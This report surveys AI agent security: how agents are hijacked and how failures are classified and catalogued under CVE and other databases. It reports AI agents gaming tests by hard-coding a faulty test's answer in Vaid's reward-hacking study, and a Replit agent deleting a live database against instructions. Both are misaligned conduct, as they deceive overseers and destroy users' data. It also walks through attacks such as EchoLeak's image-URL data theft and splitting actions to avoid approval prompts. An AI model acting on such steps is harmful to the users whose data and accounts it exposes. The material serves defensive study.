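The deputy can also be another agent. Microsoft describes a case in which a compromised agent claims a more senior role than it has, and a coordinating agent grants it extra permissions without checking the claim. The recommended remedy is to give each agent a cryptographic identity, so that its permissions do not depend on what it writes about itself.

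The usual safeguard is to ask the user before the agent does anything risky. Microsoft's red team bypassed this safeguard more consistently than any other defence. Some attacks produced so many requests that people approved them without reading them. Others divided a harmful action into steps too small to need approval. In many systems the agent also writes the summary that the user sees, so an attacker who controls the agent also controls the summary. Microsoft advises generating the summary from the tool request instead.

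An ordinary programming mistake can also defeat the safeguard. A CVE record of August 2026 in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes such a mistake in a set of agent tools from Amazon. One tool asks a person for consent before running Python code. Another, which runs several tools in one batch, passed along any extra settings it received, including one that turned off the consent request. A crafted prompt could therefore cause code to run on the agent's computer without anyone's consent. Amazon fixed the tools in version 0.8.5.

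### Spread between agents

In March 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated a worm for email assistants and named it Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988. The worm was a message with an instruction to copy it into replies, so each assistant that processed it could infect the next. They ran it only in a test environment. An instruction in plain English may work on agents from several companies, whereas the 1988 worm needed a different attack for each type of computer.

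OWASP distinguishes two kinds of failure between AI agents in a list summarized by the security company Tenable in its *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025). In "insecure inter-agent communication", an attacker forges or intercepts messages. In "cascading failures", an error grows as it passes through a chain of connected agents, which can happen without an attacker.

### Harmful action with no attacker

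In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database even though the customer had told it to change nothing. Nobody had attacked the agent. Such cases fit badly with the idea of a vulnerability as a flaw that lets someone violate a security policy, because the violation came from the product itself.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that this behaviour can spread. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on six models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. About 80% of the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

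Each agent received a programming problem and some tests to check its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of the tests' inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty. Cheating meant writing code that recognized the test and returned the wrong answer it expected.

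Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see a record of one another's submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, saying that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record but not the sentence.

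Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison alone would not prove that the record was responsible, because teammates were working on the same problem and some problems may lead to more cheating than others. In other experiments, Vaid planted the record and changed one thing at a time. The table shows the share of agents that cheated, with 78 agents in each cell.

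| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Catching the cheats only partly stopped later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

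Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats from the record because they take acceptance as permission, and also because the record shows them a method that works. There is support for both explanations, since agents copied much more when the cheats were labelled "accepted", but most also copied cheats that an automatic label had marked as rejected. Measurements inside a small open model suggest that permission matters, although their margins of error overlap.

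In a larger test, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and gave each agent six neighbours. Each network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds in the networks where the honest agents stayed silent. In the networks where they posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating was at 12% after three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Discouragement may have caused some of this cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none cheated when the record was empty.

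The effect was far from universal. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model tested, reported the faulty test all 84 times it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied such cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so which models copy more may depend on the setting. All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. It is unknown how often agents copy cheats in ordinary use.

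Based on the results, Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, which a programmer could build without changing the model. On this view, the weakness is an automatic check that the agent can both see and pass by cheating. An attacker could exploit this weakness by planting one bad example, as Vaid did.

### Five ways to classify the failures

Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, published in April 2025, used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method for working out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. It separated failures unique to agents, such as one agent impersonating another, from older ones that agents make worse, such as corrupted memory. The June 2026 revision added seven categories, including malicious tools, redirected goals, false claims of authority between agents, and text hidden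 in images to target agents that operate a computer through its screen.

The first version was mainly a forecast based on interviews and analysis. The revision draws on better evidence from a year of attacks on working systems. But Microsoft's announcement gives no counts of successful attacks, only phrases such as "very high frequency", so outsiders cannot compare the categories.

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list starts with "agent goal hijack" and also covers tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and supply chain vulnerabilities. The last entry is "rogue agents", which Tenable summarizes as compromised agents that act against their original purpose. An agent like Replit's, which caused harm without being compromised, has no obvious place on the list.

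MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' techniques in the order an attack might use them, from gaining access to stealing data. In October 2025 MITRE added 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents, developed with the security company Zenity, including corrupting an agent's memory and using its tools to send data out. Because ATLAS is organized around what attackers do, it has no natural place for harm that happens without an attacker.

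NIST has concentrated on tests and standards. In January 2025 its researchers reported using the AgentDojo tests to attack an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. A year later NIST asked the public how to secure agents. Its request covered hostile input, sabotaged models, and models that pursue the wrong goal even when nobody has interfered with them. In February 2026 NIST announced a programme to develop standards for agents.

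CWE sorts the underlying mistakes. Of the 17 weaknesses in its AI selection of 30 April 2026, MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* lists these four:

- failing to detect images or sounds that someone has altered to fool a recognition system (CWE-1039)
- failing to check the output of generative AI (CWE-1426)
- prompt injection (CWE-1427)
- running a model with settings that produce too many errors (CWE-1434)

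The rest are long-known weaknesses, such as command injection, cross-site scripting, unsafe deserialization and missing authorization. None of the 17 is specific to agents. The closest is CWE-250, "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", for which MITRE gives "Excessive Agency" as an alternate term. OWASP uses that term more broadly, and would also apply it to an agent that has only the permissions its job requires but is too free to use them without asking.

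| Scheme | What it sorts | Harm with no attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's taxonomy | Ways an agent can fail | Included |
| OWASP's agentic list | Risks, in order of importance | Partly, as cascading failures |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' techniques | Outside its scope |
| NIST's agent work | Risks to test and write standards for | Included |
| CWE's AI selection | Underlying mistakes | Partly, as unchecked output |

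Agreement between these schemes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people worked on several of them. Microsoft says that two members of its red team served on the expert review board for OWASP's agentic project. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), ATLAS developed from a list that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organizations wrote in 2020.

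### CWE after April 2026

MITRE released CWE 5.0 on 28 October 2026 with 16 new weaknesses (*News & Events*, 2026). It released version 4.21 the same day for organizations whose software cannot yet read the new format. MITRE's list of changes includes changes to the general group's connections but none to the AI-specific group's membership, so the AI-specific group still had four weaknesses.

The new format may matter more for AI than the new entries. MITRE can now record the stage of building an AI system at which a mistake arises, instead of using stages meant for ordinary software. It can also mark two entries as overlapping. That would suit the Amazon flaw, which is recorded as prompt injection although the fix concerned a setting that one tool should never have passed to another. In September MITRE invited people to join a new group that combines previously separate work on software,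 hardware and AI.

### Do agents need classes of their own?

The CWE team says it has added so few AI entries because attacks are difficult to tell from weaknesses and because AI products consist largely of ordinary software. MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* says that "many public reports of AI/ML vulnerabilities" stem from common weaknesses, and advises analysts to ask whether a flaw is unique to AI.

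Several AI agent failures resemble older software weaknesses. The one OpenClaw flaw that Microsoft singles out let an attacker hijack a web connection and take over the program when its user clicked a link. Websites had that kind of problem long before agents. Other agent failures resemble existing CWE entries when compared by underlying weakness rather than by attack. A memory that mixes a stranger's text with the user's own notes resembles CWE-501, "Trust Boundary Violation", which covers putting trusted and untrusted data in the same structure. Loading a tool description without checking where it came from is close to CWE-494, which covers downloading code without checking its integrity.

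Procedure may add to the delay. The AI working group decides whether each proposal is in scope before anyone writes the entry, according to *Leveraging Hardened Cybersecurity Frameworks for AI Security*, by Robust Intelligence, which took part in the group. The group's first entries came out in July 2024.

Microsoft, by contrast, calls the compromise of an agent's supply chain a new failure, because the target did not exist until agents began taking instructions from other people's tool descriptions. The attack changes no code, so the usual defences against malicious code miss it. Microsoft also says that testing a model by itself will not reveal false authority between agents or a contaminated session. Vaid reaches a similar conclusion from different evidence, since the same model with the same rule behaved well alone but badly in a team.

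A failure that resembles an older weakness can still deserve its own class. Cross-site request forgery deserved its own name in 2001, even though anyone could have classed it as a confused deputy problem, because it had its own repair. That repair was a secret code in each form, which nobody would have worked out from the general idea. By that standard, corrupted memory and instructions in tool descriptions can reasonably be treated as separate classes, because developers need to look for them in places that older tools do not search. The case for misuse of a user's authority is weaker, since limiting permissions is still the main remedy. Harm with no attacker probably covers several different problems, and grouping them by the absence of an attacker gives a developer little help in deciding what to fix.

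### EchoLeak under each scheme

EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and documents. The security company Aim Security found it and made it public in June 2025, after Microsoft had repaired it. Microsoft rated it critical and said that no customers had been affected. The attack worked like this:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. They are worded as if for the employee and never mention AI, which gets them past Copilot's filter for prompt injection.
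2. The employee later asks Copilot a question on a related subject, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions and puts confidential text from the documents into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, which sends the text to the attacker.

The employee did not have to open the email or click anything. Copilot removed links to outside sites but missed one way of writing them. A Content Security Policy, a browser defence designed to counter cross-site scripting, allowed images only from approved addresses, but Aim's researchers found an approved Microsoft service that would fetch an image from elsewhere.

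The table gives the closest match under each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Classification of EchoLeak |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's taxonomy | Cross-domain prompt injection, an older failure that agents make worse |
| OWASP's agentic list | Agent goal hijack |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, then theft of data through the displayed response |
| NIST's agent work | Agent hijacking through hostile data |
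| CWE | CWE-1427 for the injection and CWE-1426 for the unchecked output |

All five schemes can describe EchoLeak, which had an attacker and began with a familiar kind of injection, but they are useful in different ways. A manager can learn the kind of danger from the label "agent goal hijack". ATLAS preserves the order of events, so a defender can see two places to stop the attack. CWE-1426 points to where a reliable fix was possible. A program can refuse to load any image whose address the model wrote, whereas nobody can guarantee that the model will ignore a well-written email.

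### Milestones by December 2026

The table applies the milestones used for the older classes to the five kinds of agent failure. Figures in brackets are years since the first description. The dates of the first descriptions are the least certain, because researchers have only begun to write this history.

| Failure | First description | Settled name | Recipe or mass exploitation | First tool | AI-specific CWE entry | Fix on by default | Standard or rule |
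|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in tool descriptions | By Apr 2025 | Apr 2025 (0) | Apr 2025 (0) | Apr 2025 (0) | None | None known | None known |
| Corrupted memory | Feb 2023 | By Apr 2025 (2.2) | By Sep 2024 (1.6) | By May 2026 (3.3) | None | None known | None known |
| Misuse of a user's authority | Feb 2023, for language models | None | By May 2023 (0.3) | By Mar 2025 (2.1) | None | Partial | Apr 2025 (2.2) |
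| Spread between agents | Feb 2023 | None | Mar 2024 (1.1) | By Jan 2025 (1.9) | None | None known | None known |
| Harm with no attacker | Jun 2016 | Partial | Does not apply | By Mar 2025 (8.8) | Partial | None known | None known |

Invariant Labs released a scanner for tool descriptions in the same month as its attack. For memory poisoning, PulseAugur's *AI agents vulnerable to memory poisoning attacks, OWASP warns* mentions a program called Agent Memory Guard. For misuse of authority, the tool is CaMeL, the standard is ETSI's, and the partial default is that many agents request approval before a risky action. For harm with no attacker, the table's count starts with a 2016 AI safety paper that described reward hacking, one form of the problem. The first tool for this problem is a monitor that looks for signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning, and CWE-1426 covers part of the problem.

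The CWE column makes recognition look slower than it would if the table also counted other catalogues. If OWASP's agentic list counts as a comparable catalogue, corrupted memory had its own entry by December 2025, and the list's headings also covered tool descriptions, authority and communication between agents.

Tool poisoning went through the early steps toward recognition faster than any of the older classes except Spectre and Meltdown. Within a month it had a name, published attack instructions and a scanner. SQL injection had no settled name until it was 22 months old, and tool poisoning was still slightly younger than that in December 2026. Harm with no attacker has taken the longest, though most of that time passed before language models could take actions.

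## How the CVE system handles AI vulnerabilities

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has a CVE identifier even though Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. A similar flaw in ChatGPT would probably not get one, because OpenAI generally doesn't assign identifiers to flaws on its servers. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), the organizations that assign identifiers, can't reject a flaw merely because it involves AI under the CVE Program's rules, but the program has largely left them to decide which AI failures count as vulnerabilities. AI tools are also finding so many flaws in ordinary software that the people who process the reports are struggling to keep up.

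### From a report to a record

Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it to the company that makes the product. Under version 4.0 of the CVE Program's operational rules, which took effect in August 2024, the report then goes through these steps:

1. The company, if it is a CNA, has the first chance to assign an identifier. It decides whether the report describes a vulnerability.
2. If the evidence is reasonable and the flaw is public or soon will be, the CNA should assign an identifier.
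3. If the flaw is already public and the CNA refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organization called a Root decides instead. If it finds a vulnerability, it tells another CNA to assign the identifier.
4. The CNA publishes a record within 72 hours of making the flaw public. The record must name an affected product and a type of vulnerability, and must link to a public source.
5. NVD lists the record and may add a severity score, product details and a weakness label.

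The CVE process works well for a program that people install. The record names the program and the vulnerable versions, the owner releases a new version, and customers check which version they have. The process assumes an identifiable product, an affected version, an owner and a fix, and all four assumptions are less reliable for a language model behind an online service.

An online assistant combines a model with hidden instructions, filters and tools, and a failure may depend on several of them. A CVE record can name the whole service, and the rules provide a tag for products that exist only online. When many companies build on the same model, the rules require a separate identifier for each vulnerable application if there is a secure way to use the model, and a single identifier for all of them if there is not. Experts disagree about whether there is a secure way to use a model that is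 open to prompt injection. A CNA that is unsure should assign separate identifiers.

The company can also change the model at any time without telling its customers. The rules accept dates in place of version numbers, but often only the company knows the dates. Because a model's answers vary, an attack that works once in 20 attempts may seem to have stopped working when nobody has fixed the flaw.

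Deciding who should deal with a flaw is even harder. *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) points out that a flaw may come from bad training data, a reused model or the code around it, and that it may be impossible to prove which. For example, developers have adapted Meta's Llama models for medical use. If such a system fails, Meta and the developer can each plausibly say the other should deal with it.

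Under the CVE rules, a CNA should assign an identifier to a flaw whether or not a fix exists. Deciding when to publish is difficult because finders normally keep a flaw secret until the supplier has a patch. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report, describes participants' worry that if nobody can patch a flaw, the secrecy would have no natural end.

Microsoft decided in June 2024 to issue CVE identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services, even when customers have nothing to install. Google's cloud division followed that November. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) mention a plan for a conference panel on such "no-action CVEs". Some people doubt that these records are useful, but a customer can use one to check whether anyone stole its data before the repair.

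### What deserves an identifier

The CVE Program created an AI Working Group in August 2024, according to the security company Zafran. The CVE Program (2025) recorded in January that when the group asked its members which cases should receive identifiers, the answers were "surprisingly mixed". The program published guidance in February. By October the group had drafted a playbook for organizations that release products containing AI. It covers prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the group emphasized that most problems arise in applications of AI models and not in the models themselves. The board still wanted clearer guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

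NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for the same view. A model is a file of numbers that does nothing until a program loads it. Before giving a model an identifier, NVIDIA would ask whether it has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks security, and whether the problem is specific to that model. The answer to both is almost always no. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model can copy its behaviour or extract traces of its training data, so a separate record for each model would repeat what is true of all of them.

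NVIDIA compares this with SQL injection, where the mistake is in the application, not the database. It allows one exception, for cases where an attacker has tampered with the training data to plant a hidden behaviour. The result is then a particular compromised file, and an identifier could help people find it and stop using it.

The argument is convincing for flaws in the software that loads and runs models. The comparison with SQL injection is weaker for prompt injection, because application developers have no equivalent of the parameterized query. Models differ in how well they resist hidden instructions, so information about a specific model can help a buyer. But the buyer would learn more from a measured attack success rate than from a CVE identifier.

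OpenAI (2025) published a narrower policy on 20 November. OpenAI assigns identifiers mainly for flaws in software it distributes, such as an installable app, and only if the flaws are exploitable, important and reported by outsiders. It generally doesn't assign them for flaws on its servers. Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour are out of scope, and OpenAI asks people to report them through other channels.

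The last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the CVE Program's rules, under which a CNA must not reject a vulnerability only because it involves AI or a cloud service. The word "generally" leaves OpenAI some leeway. If the flaw is public and the CNA has announced that it won't assign an identifier, a researcher who disagrees can turn to a Root, which must decide the matter.

The table applies the three positions to some typical cases.

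| Case | CVE rules | NVIDIA | OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program runs hidden code when it loads a model file | Yes | Yes, for the program | Yes, if OpenAI distributes the program |
| Prompt injection makes an installed coding agent run commands | Yes | Yes, for the agent | Yes, if important |
| Prompt injection steals data from an online assistant | Yes, with the online-only tag | Yes, for the assistant | Generally no |
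| A jailbreak produces forbidden text | Only if it affects security | No | No |
| An attacker has planted a hidden behaviour in a model | Possibly | Possibly | Not addressed |

Critics object that many model failures therefore go unrecorded. Zafran argues that the lack of identifiers slows repairs after flaws are discovered. Bieringer and colleagues think trying to extend the existing system to AI is "doomed to fail". They agree with NVIDIA that most attacks work on nearly all models, but conclude that somebody should record which attacks people are using. Each report could demonstrate the attack on a public model, so that the affected company would not have to reveal its own. Companies could also share harmful prompts in batches, which would give everyone time to prepare.

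Neither side wants a CVE entry for every model that someone can trick, but they disagree about whether such failures need a public record at all. Bieringer and colleagues have a good case for one, since other companies would learn nothing about an attack from the access controls and monitoring that NVIDIA recommends. Their point about secrecy is weaker as an objection to CVE, because the list has always included products whose source code is secret, and many of its entries are only a sentence or two long.

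### How many AI vulnerabilities are on the list

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used software agents to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. The agents worked in an "actor-critic" arrangement, in which one proposes an answer and another criticizes it. The numbers below are calculated from the study's percentages.

| Category | Share of entries | Approximate number |
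|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaws in software used to build or run AI | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Flaws that involve attacks on the AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |
| Total | 1.57% | 2,010 |

About two-thirds of the AI-related entries were familiar kinds of flaw, which supports the working group's emphasis on applications. Entries about attacks on AI itself became more common from 2024. Some kinds of attack in NIST's classification hardly appeared, either because they are rare or because people rarely report them to CVE.

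The abstract gives no error rate, which matters because the category is so small. If the agents had wrongly put one in 200 of the roughly 126,000 unrelated entries into the second category, those 630 errors would make up almost the whole reported total. The agents probably also missed some entries that belonged there, because many CVE descriptions are too short to show that AI was involved. Maugeri recommends using the full advisories in future work.

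Security companies' counts vary even more. Expel tracked over 1,250 AI-related entries from 50 AI vendors and found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of them, or about 50. Wallarm, which sells protection for the interfaces that programs use to communicate, reported more than 400 AI vulnerabilities for 2024. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* criticizes Wallarm for counting almost any flaw connected with such an interface, even if no AI model was involved. By contrast, only 29 records had MITRE's label for prompt injection in mid-November 2026.

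Four flaws from 2025 in Black Kite's *The AI Factor* show how the number of AI vulnerabilities depends on the definition. EchoLeak and a flaw in GitHub Copilot involved prompt injection. A flaw in Claude Code, a coding agent, let an attacker get past a check on a web connection. Another in MCP Remote, a program for connecting agents to tools, let an attacker run operating-system commands, much as phf had in 1996. A count of flaws in AI products would include all four, but a count of attacks on models would include only the first two. Companies that sell AI security have a commercial reason to choose the broader definition.

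### The funding scare and the limits on NVD

CISA extended MITRE's contract to run the CVE Program just before it was due to expire in April 2025, and the list continued without interruption. Some board members had already announced a CVE Foundation that would make the program independent of a single government. The foundation's *Improving CVE* proposes, among other things, a shared system for tracking problems with assignments. This would help with AI by letting outsiders see which flaws a CNA had declined to list.

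A year later Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led CISA's work on vulnerabilities, said the contracts and funding were secure and that "Funding has never been an issue", but gave no details (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026). In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that she was leaving, in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*. The immediate danger has passed, but CISA is still the only sponsor. Cuts to its budget have led some experts to ask whether another organization should take over (Starks, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, 2026).

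NVD receives records faster than NIST can add details to them. In its notice of 15 April, NIST (2026) said it had added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and had still fallen behind. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year before. NIST now gives priority to certain groups of records, and users can email to request details on others. NIST also no longer routinely calculates its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one.

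This change affects AI products in particular. Many are new and have no known attacks, so they may not qualify for priority. The severity score and weakness label then have to come from the CNA, which is often the company that made the product. Under the rules, a CNA "should" use a CWE label but doesn't have to. As a result, NVD's counts of prompt injection will increasingly depend on how carefully companies label their own vulnerabilities.

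In August, NIST asked for ideas on modernizing the National Vulnerability Database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In reply, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek) proposed four structural changes to the whole CVE system. In September, CISA published its own plan for better records. Tom Alrich, who leads an OWASP group on product identifiers, told Starks that the plan would not solve the most important problem, the growing share of records that don't identify the affected software in machine-readable form.

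### Has AI caused a flood?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. People have disagreed ever since about whether such models have flooded the CVE list.

Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* argues that AI had not yet caused a flood of CVE records. It examined the 100 CVE Numbering Authorities that publish the most records and found that only 24 had clearly started publishing faster in the previous 18 months. The CVE list as a whole had been growing faster since October 2022, before AI could have been the reason. A person normally has to check a flaw before it becomes a CVE record, so a sudden rise in discoveries need not produce an equally sudden rise in records.

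*Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, found a much sharper change. Notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity in June 2026, about 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Both findings can be correct, because a few large organizations with early access to a powerful model could report far more serious flaws while most CNAs carried on as before.

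The totals suggest that the rise has since become broad enough to affect the whole list. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the CVE Program had published 18,247 records in 2026 by about the middle of April. Starks puts the total at over 67,000 by mid-September. That is about 48,750 more records in roughly 155 days, or about 315 a day.

| Period | New records per day |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 132 |
| January to mid-April 2026 | 174 |
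| Mid-April to mid-September 2026 | About 315 |

Forecasts for the year were too low. In February, FIRST, an association of security response teams, expected about 50,000 CVE records. Jerry Gamblin, an engineer who tracks the list, expected 70,135, but the program had almost reached that number with more than three months left.

AI is probably the main reason for the jump, because the rate rose so soon after the new models appeared, but it is unlikely to be the only one. Empirical Security saw steep rises in the output of CNAs including Patchstack and Wordfence, which specialize in flaws in WordPress and its add-ons, so small products may again account for some of the growth. The number of CNAs had also passed 500 by the end of March.

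In a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled" at an online forum on 30 July, Gamblin argued that more CVE records do not necessarily mean more danger, because only a small fraction of published flaws ever become urgent. In its notes on the forum, the CVE Program (2026) reports similar views from several other speakers. These views are reassuring for companies deciding what to patch, but somebody still has to read every report to find out which flaws are urgent.

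The people who do that work said they were under heavy strain. Some had seen ten times as many reports as before, including many duplicates and false alarms. Several said obviously bad AI-written reports were becoming rarer, but the newer ones looked professional even when wrong, so they took longer to reject. Volunteers who maintain free software had gained little from automation. Others said AI helped them reproduce flaws and write records. The participants had chosen to attend a meeting about the problem, so they may have been under more pressure than most.

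One CNA responded to the volume of vulnerabilities by putting several into a single record. Members of the CVE board objected because security tools rely on each flaw having its own identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 2 September describe a plan to require separate identifiers. Until CNAs comply, the number of records will somewhat understate the number of known flaws.

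AI might also help with the labelling that NIST has cut back, though research presented at the forum was discouraging. Language models were better at recognizing vulnerable code than at choosing the right CWE entry. They often identified the correct family of weaknesses but picked the wrong one within it.

### AI companies as numbering authorities

An AI company can be a CNA in two roles. OpenAI assigns identifiers for flaws in its own products. A company whose models search other people's software may also want to assign identifiers for the flaws they find. The CVE Program designed a trial for this second role, but the trial does not address whether a model's own failures should receive CVE records.

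The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the terms for a six-month trial that ends with a review. Participants must provide reproducible evidence, suggest a fix where possible, and have a person check each finding. They must not assign an identifier if the product's maker is a CNA. Otherwise, they contact the maker, which may choose any CNA. After 72 hours, the participant may assign the identifier and publish the record if no other CNA has done so.

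The 72-hour rule most likely determines who may write the record, not when the flaw should become public. Read alone, it would seem to let a company publish a flaw after three days, before anyone could fix it, but participants must also notify the maker before publication and have a documented disclosure process for all but minor flaws. Three days is very short for a volunteer with a day job, so AI companies may write most of the records for small projects that their models examine.

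Open-source projects can now opt in to receive reports from Anthropic that no human has reviewed, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026). These projects hear about possible flaws sooner but have to do the checking that the CVE trial expects of the finder. The US government also has a programme, Gold Eagle, to coordinate the handling of flaws that AI discovers. Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts consider the government's promises for it overblown but think it could help organizations decide what to patch first.

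The CVE trial has produced no published results so far. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 5 August state that the trial does not change the rules for existing CNAs and that the program will track feedback publicly on GitHub. According to the minutes for 19 August, the board was still discussing how outsiders understood the trial's purpose, and it decided to set up a small group on duplicate findings, credit and the limits of each CNA's authority. Those minutes list no participating companies and no records from the trial. If the six months began around August 2026, the review is due in about February 2027.

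## Separate databases for AI flaws and incidents

An AI agent that deletes a company's data without an attacker's help doesn't normally get a CVE identifier, and neither does a trick that makes several companies' chatbots give forbidden answers. Other collections record such cases. AVID and Mozilla's 0DIN concentrate on flaws, and MITRE ATLAS on attacks. The AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, concentrate on harm. None of the six has a role like CVE's in everyday security work, and they share no identifiers, so it is hard to tell when two of them describe the same case.

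### Records of flaws and records of harm

A record of an AI flaw should list the affected model or version and the steps that cause the failure, so that somebody can reproduce the problem and fix it. A record of an incident should show who was harmed and how. A flaw can exist for years without harming anyone, and an incident can become public while nobody outside the company knows the cause.

| Collection | What a record describes | Who submits | Who reviews | Size | Who runs or funds it |
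|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | One observed failure of an AI system | Anyone; also imports from other lists | AVID's team | 277 reports added in its 2026 relaunch | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit |
| 0DIN | A flaw in an AI model, often a jailbreak | Researchers, for a reward | 0DIN's team | – | Mozilla |
| MITRE ATLAS | An attack, step by step | Companies and researchers | MITRE | About 50 case studies in February 2026 | MITRE and partners |
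| AI Incident Database | Harm or near harm | Anyone | Human editors | Numbers up to 1828 in November 2026 | Responsible AI Collaborative, through donations and sponsors |
| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy | Anyone | Independent researchers | – | Independent project |
| OECD monitor | Harm or possible harm in the news | Nobody; software collects it | Language models | About 19,660 entries in December 2026 | OECD and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation |

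A dash means that no reliable current figure is available. The other sizes are not comparable, because the collections count different things.

### AVID, 0DIN and ATLAS

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) started with 13 "vulnerabilities" and five "reports". A report describes one occurrence of a failure. AVID uses "vulnerability" for a failure that recurs, which is closer to a class of flaws than to a single flaw in one product.

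In 2026 AVID narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI, including agents and the tools for building them. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that the 277 new reports came from published CVE entries, automated tests of models, 0DIN's jailbreaks and a list of flaws in the agent framework OpenClaw. AVID has stopped adding "vulnerabilities" for now because people in the field have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. Collecting reports before settling that definition is sensible. MITRE also numbered individual cases first and sorted them into weaknesses years later.

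AVID's report count is a poor measure of how many different flaws it contains. In AVID's *Database*, the first 58 records of 2026 all repeat CVE entries. They include SQL injection in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting models to data, and cross-site scripting in an IBM product. One concerns Microsoft accounts and has no obvious connection with AI. Most of the next 66 records describe jailbreaks with names such as "Hex Recipe Book". After those, more than 50 records concern a single Chinese model, Kimi K2, one for each test in a scanner called garak. Running garak on ten more models could add hundreds of records without revealing a new kind of flaw.

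Mozilla's 0DIN pays researchers who find flaws in AI systems and coordinates with the companies affected. AVID has copies of jailbreak findings, mostly dated February 2026. Most of them apply to several companies' models, and AVID classes most as "measurements", meaning that they come with data and a metric. Such a collection is useful because a CVE record names particular products, which makes it a less natural place for a technique that works on many of them.

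MITRE ATLAS publishes case studies that break an attack into steps, and accepts private reports of incidents. In February, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of the AI agent OpenClaw. In one case, a researcher exploited weaknesses in a marketplace's interface to make a malicious add-on look trustworthy, and the add-on recorded more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. Another case, a one-click takeover of the agent, has its own CVE identifier. Sundar (2026), who directs research at the MITRE centre that published the work, invited companies to help expand ATLAS.

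### The incident collections

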